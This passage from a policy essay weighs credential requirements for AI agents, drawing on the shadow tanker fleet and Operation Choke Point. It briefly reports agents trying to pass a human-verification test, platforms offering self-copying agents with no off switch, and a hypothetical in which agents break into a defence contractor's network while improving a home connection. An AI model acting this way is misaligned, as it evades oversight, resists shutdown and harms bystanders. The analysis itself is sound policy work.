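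The records that deployers keep therefore seem to deter these offenders from using hosted models. But the offenders can instead run a model offline, which leaves no such records and involves no counterparty that a credential requirement could apply to. Much of this activity is done by people using image generators, not by agents, but an agent doing the same work offline would be just as far out of reach.

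A harm can have victims even when it involves no counterparty. Some of the images show survivors, whom IWF's analysts recognise from photographs of real abuse, in scenes that never took place. Others are altered versions of ordinary pictures of children who were never physically abused.

Selling the images involves more dealings with other parties than making them does. Sellers advertise on ordinary websites, move buyers to encrypted apps and sometimes accept only cryptocurrency. A website can close the advertiser's account, and an exchange may be able to identify a seller who converts the proceeds. Offenders also swap material for free in closed groups and over encrypted connections between their own computers. IWF believes that it cannot see a substantial proportion of the material for this reason.

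Criminal law can apply to the operator without involving a counterparty. In March 2026 the British Parliament was close to passing a bill that would make it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model designed to produce such images. The police would still have to find the computer, but they would not have to show that its owner had bought or sold anything.

Fraud needs at least two services, one to reach victims and one to collect their money. A scammer's agent can write thousands of messages offline, but the companies that carry the messages and the payments can still intervene. Breaking into a computer system may require only an internet connection and other people's accounts, though an intruder who wants a ransom also needs a way to collect it.

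A credential requirement generally has the greatest reach over activity that ordinary law already handles best. An online shop, for example, needs a web address, suppliers, a card account and a delivery company, and it needs most of them again for every order. Each keeps records, and a refusal by any one of them may be enough to stop the shop. But most such shops are lawful, and the typical harm is a late parcel or an unpaid bill, which contract law can already deal with once the customer knows who the seller is. Fake shops are an important exception.

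The earlier coverage calculation assumed that 60% of harmful episodes involve dealing with a counterparty, but the share varies by harm. It would be close to zero for images that people make and keep at home, and close to 100% for a business.

### Hobbyists, firms and careless owners

Ines, the hobbyist whose agent overbooked the hotel in Porto, needs a bank card, an email account and shops that will sell to her agent. If a shop refuses the agent, she can place the order herself, though this is less convenient. Her card and main accounts are already in her name, and she has no particular reason to hide.

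There is little evidence on how much damage hobbyists' agents do. Cowen and Pearson write that thousands of people have set OpenClaw agents free, but they don't count any resulting harm. They are more concerned with fairness. OpenClaw comes with a file describing the agent's character, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An owner who keeps that file has set up the agent the same way as everyone else, so if it causes harm, the owner may just have been unlucky. A credential would help the victim find the owner, but a court would still have to decide whether the owner was at fault.

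A firm depends on more gatekeepers than a hobbyist does, including a bank, suppliers and usually an insurer, and it would struggle to replace them all at once. These companies generally know who the firm is already, so a credential adds less. Hugging Face, for example, ran open-weight agents on its own machines when it investigated the July attack, and anyone harmed by those agents would have known to sue Hugging Face. It used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, because the safety filters on the commercial models it tried first had blocked the attack records it needed to analyse.

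Cowen and Pearson describe an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that existing American law lets someone create a limited liability company, put an autonomous system in charge of it and then withdraw every human member. Other scholars dispute this. If Bayern is right, such a company could have a genuine entry in the business register but no human owner. A shell company with an owner on record but no money can be almost as little help to a victim. An issuer that only confirmed that a company existed would give credentials to both kinds of company.

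Careless owners can harm people who have no dealings with their agents. Arbel and colleagues invent a case set in 2030, in which a householder tells an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts a group of agents, some based on a cheap open-source model, and they look for other wireless networks nearby. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network, but by then the open-source agents no longer exist.

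The contractor was a victim and had no chance to ask for a credential. But the agents in the story also consulted a counterparty, an online service that maps wireless networks. If the service had asked for a credential and kept a record, the investigators could have traced the agents' use of it to the householder. They still might not have learned which agent chose the contractor's network, or whether the householder should have foreseen it.

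If the owner has died, the companies most likely to stop the agent are the electricity supplier and the internet provider, which would cut off service over unpaid bills without knowing about the agent. That could take months, and it wouldn't work if the agent had access to the account that paid the bills.

### Criminals and the people who front for them

An organised criminal group needs some of the same services as a business. It has to contact victims and collect money, and it may need a website. The spam trade showed that card payments can be a weak point, but also that a profitable group can buy replacement accounts. A criminal group can also use stolen accounts or take payment in stablecoins.

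Another substitute is a person who acts as a front. The agent, or the criminal behind it, pays somebody to open a bank account, register an agent or buy a computer. The front shows genuine documents, so a bank sees a real customer with a real address. After passing the check, the front hands over the login details.

The bank's check has worked as intended, and the victim can find the account holder. But the front probably has little money, and Cowen and Pearson would not want banks to turn away poorer customers to prevent this.

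Lawyers call a person or company in this position judgment-proof. A lawsuit deters someone only up to the value of what a court can take from them, a problem the economist Steven Shavell formalised. A front who owns $2,000 has no more to fear from a $200,000 claim than from a $2,000 one. The possibility of prison is a better deterrent, but only if the front understands what they are taking part in, and some may believe they have a job processing payments from home.

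Fronts still cost money, and gatekeepers can raise that cost relative to what the criminals take. Suppose a front charges $500 and the bank closes the account at the first complaint, after $20,000 of stolen money has passed through it. The front has cost the criminals 2.5% of their takings. If the bank let a new account move only $1,000 before the first complaint, the cost would rise to 50%. These numbers are invented, but limits on new accounts could do more against fronts than a stricter identity check, because a front passes the check with a real identity. The limits would also inconvenience honest new customers.

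A front is useful to an agent as long as anti-fraud systems screen for programs, but an agent can also try to do without one. Cowen and Pearson report that observers caught agents in AI Village, an experiment in which several agents work together on a new goal each week, trying to complete a test meant to confirm that they were human. Passing such a test might get an agent a free email account, but to open a bank account it would normally need a person's documents.

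### Agents with no owner

An agent that nobody operates has to find its own computing power. While it stays on an abandoned machine, it depends on no gatekeeper except the utilities. To move or copy itself, it has to rent a server, break into one, or use one of the many machines left open to the internet. It can hold stablecoins, but it can't pass a bank's identity check without a front or a stolen identity.

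Some people create ownerless agents deliberately. Cowen and Pearson report that platforms already let people create agents that keep no logs, have no off switch, hold cryptocurrency, and can duplicate themselves when somebody tries to stop them. They don't say how many people have used these platforms, or whether the agents last long. Researchers also test whether models can acquire money and computing power without help, but those tests don't measure how many ownerless agents exist.

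Tracing doesn't help against an agent like this, because it leads to nobody. Refusal can still make it harder for the agent to operate. Rajagopalan, who proposed treating unregistered agents like stateless ships, argues that the cost of operating outside lawful infrastructure "rises with every provider that complies". That seems largely right, but the agent needs only one provider that doesn't comply, and if that provider is cheap, the other providers' refusals add little to the agent's costs.

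When agents start other agents in a long chain, investigators may be unable to connect the last agent to the person who started the first, which has the same effect as if it had no owner. A credential would help only if each agent in the chain had to show who created it, and an agent trying to hide would omit this information.

### Sanctioned states

A government can supply itself with most of what gatekeepers might refuse. It can run models in its own data centres, move money through its own banks and issue genuine passports to its agents' operators. It still needs foreign companies to do things abroad, such as renting a server close to its targets or selling stolen cryptocurrency, but it can approach them through fronts. Foreign courts can't do much to the officials responsible.

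A government could also issue credentials to agents with no intention of holding anyone to account. A website that asked which registry vouched for such an agent would get a truthful answer, but the registry would be that government's. Nobody knows how this would work out for agents, but something very similar has happened with ship registries.

### What happened to the stateless ships

The proposal to treat an unregistered agent as a stateless ship assumes that refusal works reasonably well at sea. Tankers under sanctions have tested that assumption since 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Western governments began to restrict Russia's oil trade. These tankers form a "shadow fleet", a group of ships, often old and with unclear owners, that carry cargo outside the usual system of insurance and supervision. North Korea and Iran had used similar ships for years before the invasion.

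In October 2025 the shadow fleet included 977 tankers above 34,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), or 17.3% of all tankers of that size, according to Freight News' *Shadow tanker fleet expands*. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), from the Ukrainian research center KSE Institute, counts only the ships that carried Russian oil in a single month. It found 285 tankers in October 2026. The 184 that belonged to the shadow fleet carried about 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels that Russia exported by sea each day.

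Many countries register ships for foreign owners, and some impose few requirements. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a ship expelled by one registry can often get a new flag within days. When Liberia removed tankers belonging to Russia's state shipping company, Gabon's registry quickly took them. A private company in the United Arab Emirates ran that registry on Gabon's behalf.

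Western governments pressed the registries to stop. In May 2025, 22% of the shadow fleet's ships still flew Panama's flag, more than any other, according to S&P Global (2025). Panama has since cut the number of sanctioned shadow ships on its register by almost two-thirds, and Barbados and Palau have removed all of theirs, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026) by CREA, a research organisation that tracks Russia's fuel exports.

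The ships then moved to other registries. KSE Institute found that 41 tankers carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea in the year to November 2026, and that 20 of them had come from the registries of Cameroon or Sierra Leone. Twelve of the 41 have already changed flags again.

Other owners turned to false flags, claiming a registration that the ship doesn't have. Criminals run some fake registries, setting up websites that imitate a country's maritime authority and issuing forged certificates, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*. A few ships have claimed the flags of countries that have no international registry. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, knew of 587 ships under false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April.

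Among tankers carrying Russian oil, however, false flags are becoming less common. Forty shadow ships were using them at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier (Wickenden, 2026, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). The two trends are compatible because the International Maritime Organization counts ships of every kind worldwide.

CREA attributes the fall to detentions. A ship with a false flag is legally stateless, and a foreign warship may board a ship on the high seas if it suspects the ship has no nationality. On 1 December 2026 a European Union naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on that suspicion and confirmed that it was stateless.

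Government force therefore reduced the number of ships flying false flags. Refusals by registries had, if anything, pushed ships towards using them. This is a serious problem for the comparison with agents, because a navy can see a tanker from the air and board it, but nobody can seize a home computer running an agent without first learning which home it is in.

The tankers kept sailing, and many registered in Russia, which gave them a valid flag and protection from that kind of boarding. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 ships joined the Russian register, and 87% were already under sanctions, CREA reports. More than half had flown at least one false flag between being sanctioned and joining. The pace then increased, and 86 more ships joined between the start of July and early October, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at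 Record Pace* (2026). By October, Russian-flagged ships delivered 47% of the shadow fleet's oil, up from 6% a year earlier, Wickenden found.

Russia did lose something by this. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* points out that Moscow had benefited from keeping its distance from the ships and avoiding direct responsibility for them. Anyone can now see which government is responsible for a Russian-flagged tanker, but that doesn't make the government act. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month. According to CREA, Russia mounted no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

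A credential from a hostile government's registry could have the same defect, but websites would be freer than navies to ignore it. Foreign warships have to respect the rights that a valid flag gives a ship, whereas a website can stop accepting an issuer's credentials at any time. Websites would need to know which issuers to reject, however, and shipping registries have been poor at sharing such information. RUSI notes that only 13 of them belong to a database set up for the purpose. It wants the Financial Action Task Force to assess ship registries when it reviews countries' controls on money laundering.

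### Insurance, ports and the price of refusal

Insurers and ports have also acted as gatekeepers. Britain asks passing tankers for proof of insurance, and had challenged 343 ships by July 2025, according to RUSI. The scheme is voluntary, but RUSI judges that it encouraged openness among ships that depend on European ports. Ships that don't need those ports have less reason to answer. In August 2025, a sanctioned tanker under a false flag appeared off Ireland, apparently to avoid the checks in the English Channel.

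Replacement insurers also appeared. In October 2026, 78 of the 184 shadow tankers carrying Russian oil had Russian insurance. Others have relied on worthless policies. RUSI describes a sham insurer in Norway, Ro Marine, which issued documents with no money or official approval behind them. A port that asked only to see a certificate would have accepted these documents, much as a shop might accept a credential from an issuer that checks nothing.

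Western companies still have some influence over Russian oil shipping. In October 2026, tankers owned or insured in the G7 and allied countries carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to Wickenden. These ships can't easily ignore Western rules, but sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60%.

Refusal made the trade more expensive. Owners of old tankers would ordinarily sell them for scrap, but buyers for the shadow fleet pay far more than the scrap price. Freight News repeats an estimate by the investigative outlet Follow the Money that Western shipowners have earned over $6 billion from such sales. Some of the added expense therefore went to companies in the refusing countries. The shadow fleet's ships averaged 20.2 years old, compared with 15 for other tankers, which raises the risk of an accident. Coastal countries have to pay for the clean-up if the insurance turns out to be worthless.

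The extra cost has not stopped Russia from exporting oil. Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuel exports in October 2026, the most since December 2022. Prices drove the increase and the volume exported hardly changed that month, so the figure doesn't prove that the refusals failed. Nobody knows how much Russia would have exported without them. So far, the refusals have most clearly affected which flags the ships fly, who insures them and how old they are.

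The shadow fleet is a severe test of refusal by counterparties, because a government with hundreds of millions of euros a day at stake, as Russia has, is about the hardest operator to stop. Most tankers of the same size stayed out of the shadow fleet, though their owners could also have left the regulated system. A hobbyist or an ordinary firm has much less to gain than Russia from avoiding the rules, and would probably register.

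The table rates how far each kind of gatekeeper reaches each operator, assuming the law requires credentials and the agent's model runs on private hardware. Reach is strong if the operator needs the service and cannot easily replace it, partial if substitutes exist or the service is involved in only some of the harm, and absent if the operator can usually do without it. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of this.

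| Operator | Websites and messaging services | Banks and card companies | Cloud hosts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Partial | Strong | Absent | Websites may not recognise the agent |
| Firm | Strong | Strong | Partial | Shell companies with no assets |
| Careless owner | Partial | Partial | Absent | Harm to bystanders who never dealt with the agent |
| Organised criminals | Partial | Partial | Partial | Fronts, stolen accounts and stablecoins |
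| Sanctioned state | Partial | Partial | Absent | Its own data centres, banks and issuers |
| Agent with no owner | Partial | Partial | Partial | Fronts, stablecoins and machines left open to the internet |

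## What credential requirements would cost lawful users

Gatekeepers have the most power over hobbyists and ordinary firms, most of which run their agents lawfully. These lawful users would therefore bear much of the burden of a credential requirement, and for some of them it would go far beyond paperwork.

### People who need their own agent

Some people run an agent at home because no company's service suits them. The pressure towards certified deployers that Chan and colleagues feared in *Visibility into AI Agents* would affect them most. A deployer might keep intrusive logs because a government requires them or because the deployer has captured its regulator. It might also serve some languages badly. A speaker of a small language may depend on a downloaded model that a volunteer has fine-tuned, and large deployers might not offer anything similar.

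Others want to save money. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch prices, an agent that reads 2 million tokens a day and writes 100,000 costs $5 a day, or $150 a month. Running a smaller model on a computer the operator already owns might use 2 kilowatt-hours a day, which at 20 cents each comes to $12 a month. (Deployers also sell smaller models for less, so the real saving is often smaller.)

The objection is much stronger for disabled customers. If a shop refuses Ines's agent, she can order the suitcase herself. A blind customer may be using an agent because the shop's pages don't work with other software, so refusing the agent amounts to refusing the customer. The shop could exempt disabled people, but it would have to ask them for proof of disability, which is another credential.

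Nobody has counted how many people are in these positions. A free, automatic credential would spare most of them, but a shop would learn little about the operator from it.

### A record of the agent is a record of its user

Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over people's errands, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the people. Suppose that in one week Ines's agent orders a pregnancy test, contacts a divorce lawyer and renews her union membership. Each site learns one fact, but a registry that confirms the agent's credential to all three sites could connect those facts, even if it gave each site a different pseudonym. At 40 checks a day, the registry would have 14,600 entries about Ines after a year.

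A better design could avoid this by having the registry sign the credential once, so that sites could check the signature without contacting the registry about each visit. Sites would then be slower to learn that somebody had stolen the credential, unless it expired quickly or the registry published a list of cancelled credentials.

When records must exist, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting who can see them. Researchers might get only statistics, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing a name. These limits work only if the record-keeper is secure and the government respects them. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues note that an attacker could steal a database linking IDs to people, and that an overreaching government could demand it.

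Chan and colleagues also expect pressure to attach more information to an ID over time, especially anything that seems to predict fraud. Sites could then refuse people because they resemble past offenders. They compare this to software for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English.

### Cloudflare's list

A credential is useful only if the companies between agents and websites accept it. The most prominent of these is Cloudflare, which keeps a list of signed agents. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an essay for Agent Community, Nemethi (2025) supports the signature protocol but objects to how Cloudflare runs the list. Operators had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare removed agents whose traffic dropped off and relisted them when it returned.

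Nemethi grants that this keeps the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but it puts new and niche agents at a disadvantage and makes Cloudflare the judge of who belongs. A minimum volume is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but Ines could not meet it, because her agent may book one hotel a year. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, Ingram is also uneasy about one company deciding which agents count as trusted. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* predicts that large companies will pay for their AI crawlers' access, while academic researchers and small start-ups will lose theirs.

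Cloudflare's stated position overlaps with that of its critics. Its *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed an open format for registries, so that any website could find and check an agent's keys. Cloudflare also favours anonymous credentials and wants the user's software to keep control. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes the company's aim as proving "behavior without proving identity".

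Still, Cloudflare's products give it a lot of influence. It filters bots and assesses how far to trust them, and it has announced wallets that will give agents a verifiable identity and a way to pay. It could challenge an agent on a shop's behalf and also supply the agent's owner with the means to pass. At present a shop can ignore Cloudflare's list. If the law required shops to check credentials, many would probably adopt the list of whichever company already handled their traffic, because they would need to show that they had checked.

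### Operation Choke Point

The American government has tried to stop wrongdoers through intermediaries before, and lawful businesses complained that they lost their bank accounts as a result. In November 2012, lawyers at the Department of Justice proposed Operation Choke Point. To stop fraudulent merchants from taking consumers' money, they planned to investigate the banks and payment processors that served those merchants. The department issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013, according to *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the main American bank regulators.

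The legal basis for Operation Choke Point was weak. The House Oversight Committee's *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a staff report from the committee's Republican majority, quotes the department's internal memos. The department issued its subpoenas under a 1989 law about fraud affecting banks, and it did not need a judge's approval. In one memo, the department conceded that Congress had not designed the law mainly for consumer fraud and that the banks under investigation had suffered no actual losses.

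Banks began to close accounts, particularly those of payday lenders, which make small short-term loans. The committee quotes letters from four banks to lenders and similar businesses. The banks cite regulatory trends, regulators' scrutiny, risk tolerance and, in Bank of Hawaii's case, the rising expense of serving such customers. None of the quoted passages names Operation Choke Point, so they don't prove that it caused the closures. But the expense is worrying for people like Ines, because a bank that finds a payday lender too expensive to check is unlikely to spend more on checking a hobbyist.

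In September 2013, Justice Department officials described banks' retreat from online payday lenders as a "significant accomplishment". They recognised that banks might have dropped legitimate lenders too, but wrote that solving this "should be left to legitimate lenders themselves", who could try to convince the banks that they were legitimate.

Official accounts disagree about how far the pressure went. The House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014) concluded that the FDIC meant to influence banks when it published a list of "high-risk" merchants, which included gun sellers and coin dealers. The FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency used the list to target banks. In a sample of 23 institutions, payday lenders were the only customers the inspector general found that banks had been pressured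 to refuse, though the list had given some bankers the impression that the FDIC disapproved of the other merchants too. The Justice Department's internal ethics office found no effort to improperly pressure lawful businesses, according to JD Supra.

The case that regulators pressured banks over payday lenders is therefore strong, and much stronger than the case about gun sellers. But the sample wasn't statistical, so it can't rule out pressure elsewhere.

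Some intermediaries also went further than the government asked. The Intercept's *More Trump Populism* (2017) defends the operation as successful work against fraud. It reports that a processor owned by JPMorgan Chase turned down a condom company, and that a trade group for processors warned congressional staff that its members would start cutting off products liberals liked, such as birth control. On this account, some of the harm to lawful businesses came from companies that exaggerated the rule, perhaps to discredit it.

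The Justice Department confirmed in August 2017 that Operation Choke Point was over, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Justice Department Formally Ends ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2017). In its letter, quoted in Manatt's *Regulators Repudiate Operation Choke Point at Lawmakers’ Request*, the department called the initiative misguided but added that some of the subpoenas had uncovered other crimes.

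A similar dispute followed over cryptocurrency. Broughel describes "pause" letters in which the FDIC urged banks to hold off on serving crypto clients. The industry named the episode Operation Choke Point 2.0. A request to pause is hard to challenge because it is neither a ban nor a decision, and the client who loses the account may never see the letter.

### Whether an open law would prevent the same abuse

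Broughel thinks regulators in both episodes chose the wrong target, not the wrong technique. They went after lawful businesses, and they used bank supervision because no statute would have let them do it directly. In Broughel's view, a defensible rule would target conduct that nobody defends, openly and through law.

The first condition offers less protection than it seems to. Operation Choke Point's declared target was fraud, which nobody defends either, and in January 2014 the department assured bankers that it had no interest in discouraging lawful conduct. Lawful lenders still lost their accounts because banks found it easier to drop a whole category of customer than to sort the honest ones from the rest. A credential requirement encourages the same shortcut. Its purpose might be to stop fraud, but shops would refuse any agent without a credential, and many people would defend running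 such an agent.

Openness would help more, because legislators would have to vote for the requirement, operators could read it, and a court could review it. None of this was true of an examiner's phone call. But a broad law leaves room for abuse even when officials stay within it. The FDIC's inspector general describes a 2011 campaign against bank loans to people awaiting tax refunds. To force one bank to stop making these loans, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. The inspector general criticised the FDIC's methods but concluded that the action fell within the agency's statutory powers.

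A law on agents would therefore need to be narrow as well as open. It could list the only grounds for denying a credential and require officials to record every request to refuse somebody. The FDIC adopted a similar recording rule for bank accounts after the controversy. The law could also protect a business from liability if it served an agent after a proper check, which would remove much of the incentive to refuse doubtful cases. Even then, a later legislature could add grounds for denial, and the registry would already exist.

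President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), condemns banks' refusal to serve customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that a bank disfavours for political reasons. It calls for decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It also tells regulators to stop using reputation risk, the risk that a customer could damage a bank's good name, in ways that could lead to such refusals.

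The FDIC and the OCC, which regulates national banks, have barred themselves from criticising a bank over reputation risk, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026), and it covers informal criticism, according to the FDIC's summary.

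The order would do little for Ines. It covers only financial companies, so it doesn't apply to a shop or to Cloudflare, and it gives customers no right to sue. A bank that refused her agent because of fraud would not be acting for political reasons. Refusing every agent without a credential partly conflicts with the order's call for individual analysis, but a statute requiring refusal would override an executive order.

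The rule also restrains only regulators, but banks turn customers away on their own initiative. In October 2026 the OCC reported that the nine largest banks it oversees had denied services under their own reputation-risk policies (Compliance Week, *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks*, 2026). Experts saw political motives behind that finding (Compliance Week, *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report*, 2026). Whether or not they are right, access to banking has become a political dispute, and access for agents could easily become one too.

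### Narrower requirements

Several changes would reduce the cost to lawful users, and each gives up some coverage.

Limiting the requirement to high-stakes dealings would exempt most hobbyists, but it would miss harm done in small steps, like Ines's twenty reservations, and a fraudster could split a large payment into small ones. Chan and colleagues also suggest concentrating on businesses, perhaps only those above a certain size, but a fraudster could then claim to be a private individual.

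Sites could serve agents without a credential, but more slowly. If a site allowed one request every ten seconds, an errand that took 500 requests would last about 83 minutes, which Ines could tolerate if her agent worked overnight. A spammer who wanted 10,000 accounts at one an hour would need 417 days. But the spammer could appear as 1,000 different visitors and finish in ten hours, so the limit works only if the site can tell that the visitors are connected. The limit also wouldn't hinder a fraud that needs only one payment.

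With several competing issuers, no single company could shut someone out. If each of five issuers independently rejected 5% of lawful applicants and 90% of fraudsters, almost every lawful applicant could get a credential from at least one. But 41% of fraudsters who tried all five would also get one (1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41), compared with 10% if there were only one issuer. In practice, the issuers would make some of the same mistakes, which would weaken both effects. Competition could also lead issuers to relax their checks to win customers, as some ship registries have done.

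A right of appeal would reduce coverage only slightly if the refusal stood until the appeal was decided. If the operator kept access in the meantime, a fraudster could appeal just to gain a few weeks. A right of appeal would also have answered one complaint about Operation Choke Point, which left lenders to plead with banks that had no duty to listen. It makes the most sense against an issuer or a bank, whose refusal can affect someone for years. Hardly anyone would appeal against a shop over a €90 suitcase.

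The mildest remedy is Chan and colleagues' alternative to refusal, which would count a credential in the operator's favour in court. They cite two American precedents. Regulators can take good security practices into account when they penalise breaches of health-privacy law, and the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed to shield companies that follow best practice from private lawsuits. Nobody would lose access, but unlike refusal, this remedy would not reach operators whom nobody can find. It can also leave victims with part of their losses. If Ines's credential halved the €6,000 she owed for twenty rooms at €300 each, the hotel would bear the other €3,000. Reducing only her fines would avoid that.

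### A hobbyist and a determined criminal

The requirement is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the burden on everyone else. This example uses the earlier group of 1,000 operators, 990 lawful and 10 fraudulent, with invented amounts. Registering costs a lawful operator €20 in time and fees, being shut out costs a lawful operator €100 a year, and each fraudster steals €20,000 a year unless stopped. The last column shows how many of the ten fraudsters the requirement would have to stop in a year to cover its cost to lawful operators.

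| Design | Lawful operators who register | Lawful operators shut out | Their total cost | Fraudsters it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict registry for all dealings | 594 | 396 | €51,480 | 2.6 of 10 |
| Registry that most people can use | 940 | 50 | €23,800 | 1.2 of 10 |
| Strict registry, large payments only | 59 | 40 | €5,180 | 0.3 of 10 |

The third row assumes that one lawful operator in ten makes large payments. The table leaves out careless operators. Registration would let their victims find them, and a spending limit in the credential might prevent some accidents, so counting these benefits would lower the thresholds somewhat. The table also leaves out the loss of privacy, which would raise the thresholds.

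Whether a registry would stop even one or two fraudsters in ten depends on what it costs them to get around it. If a borrowed credential cost 2.5% of the takings, like the front in the earlier example, few would give up. If Ines's agent buys only a suitcase, €20 is 22% of the price. Requiring agents to post a deposit as well would widen the difference in burden. A €1,000 deposit would put off most hobbyists, but a fraudster could pay it out of the first theft. Cowen and Pearson compare capital requirements to a tax that pushes activity elsewhere if it is too high.

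At ordinary shops and websites, a credential requirement would burden hobbyists more than it hindered criminals, because many lawful people make small purchases there and a criminal can easily go elsewhere or use someone else's name. The trade-off is better for large transfers and new bank accounts, because few hobbyists' agents need either and a bank can limit how much a criminal moves through a new account before the first complaint.
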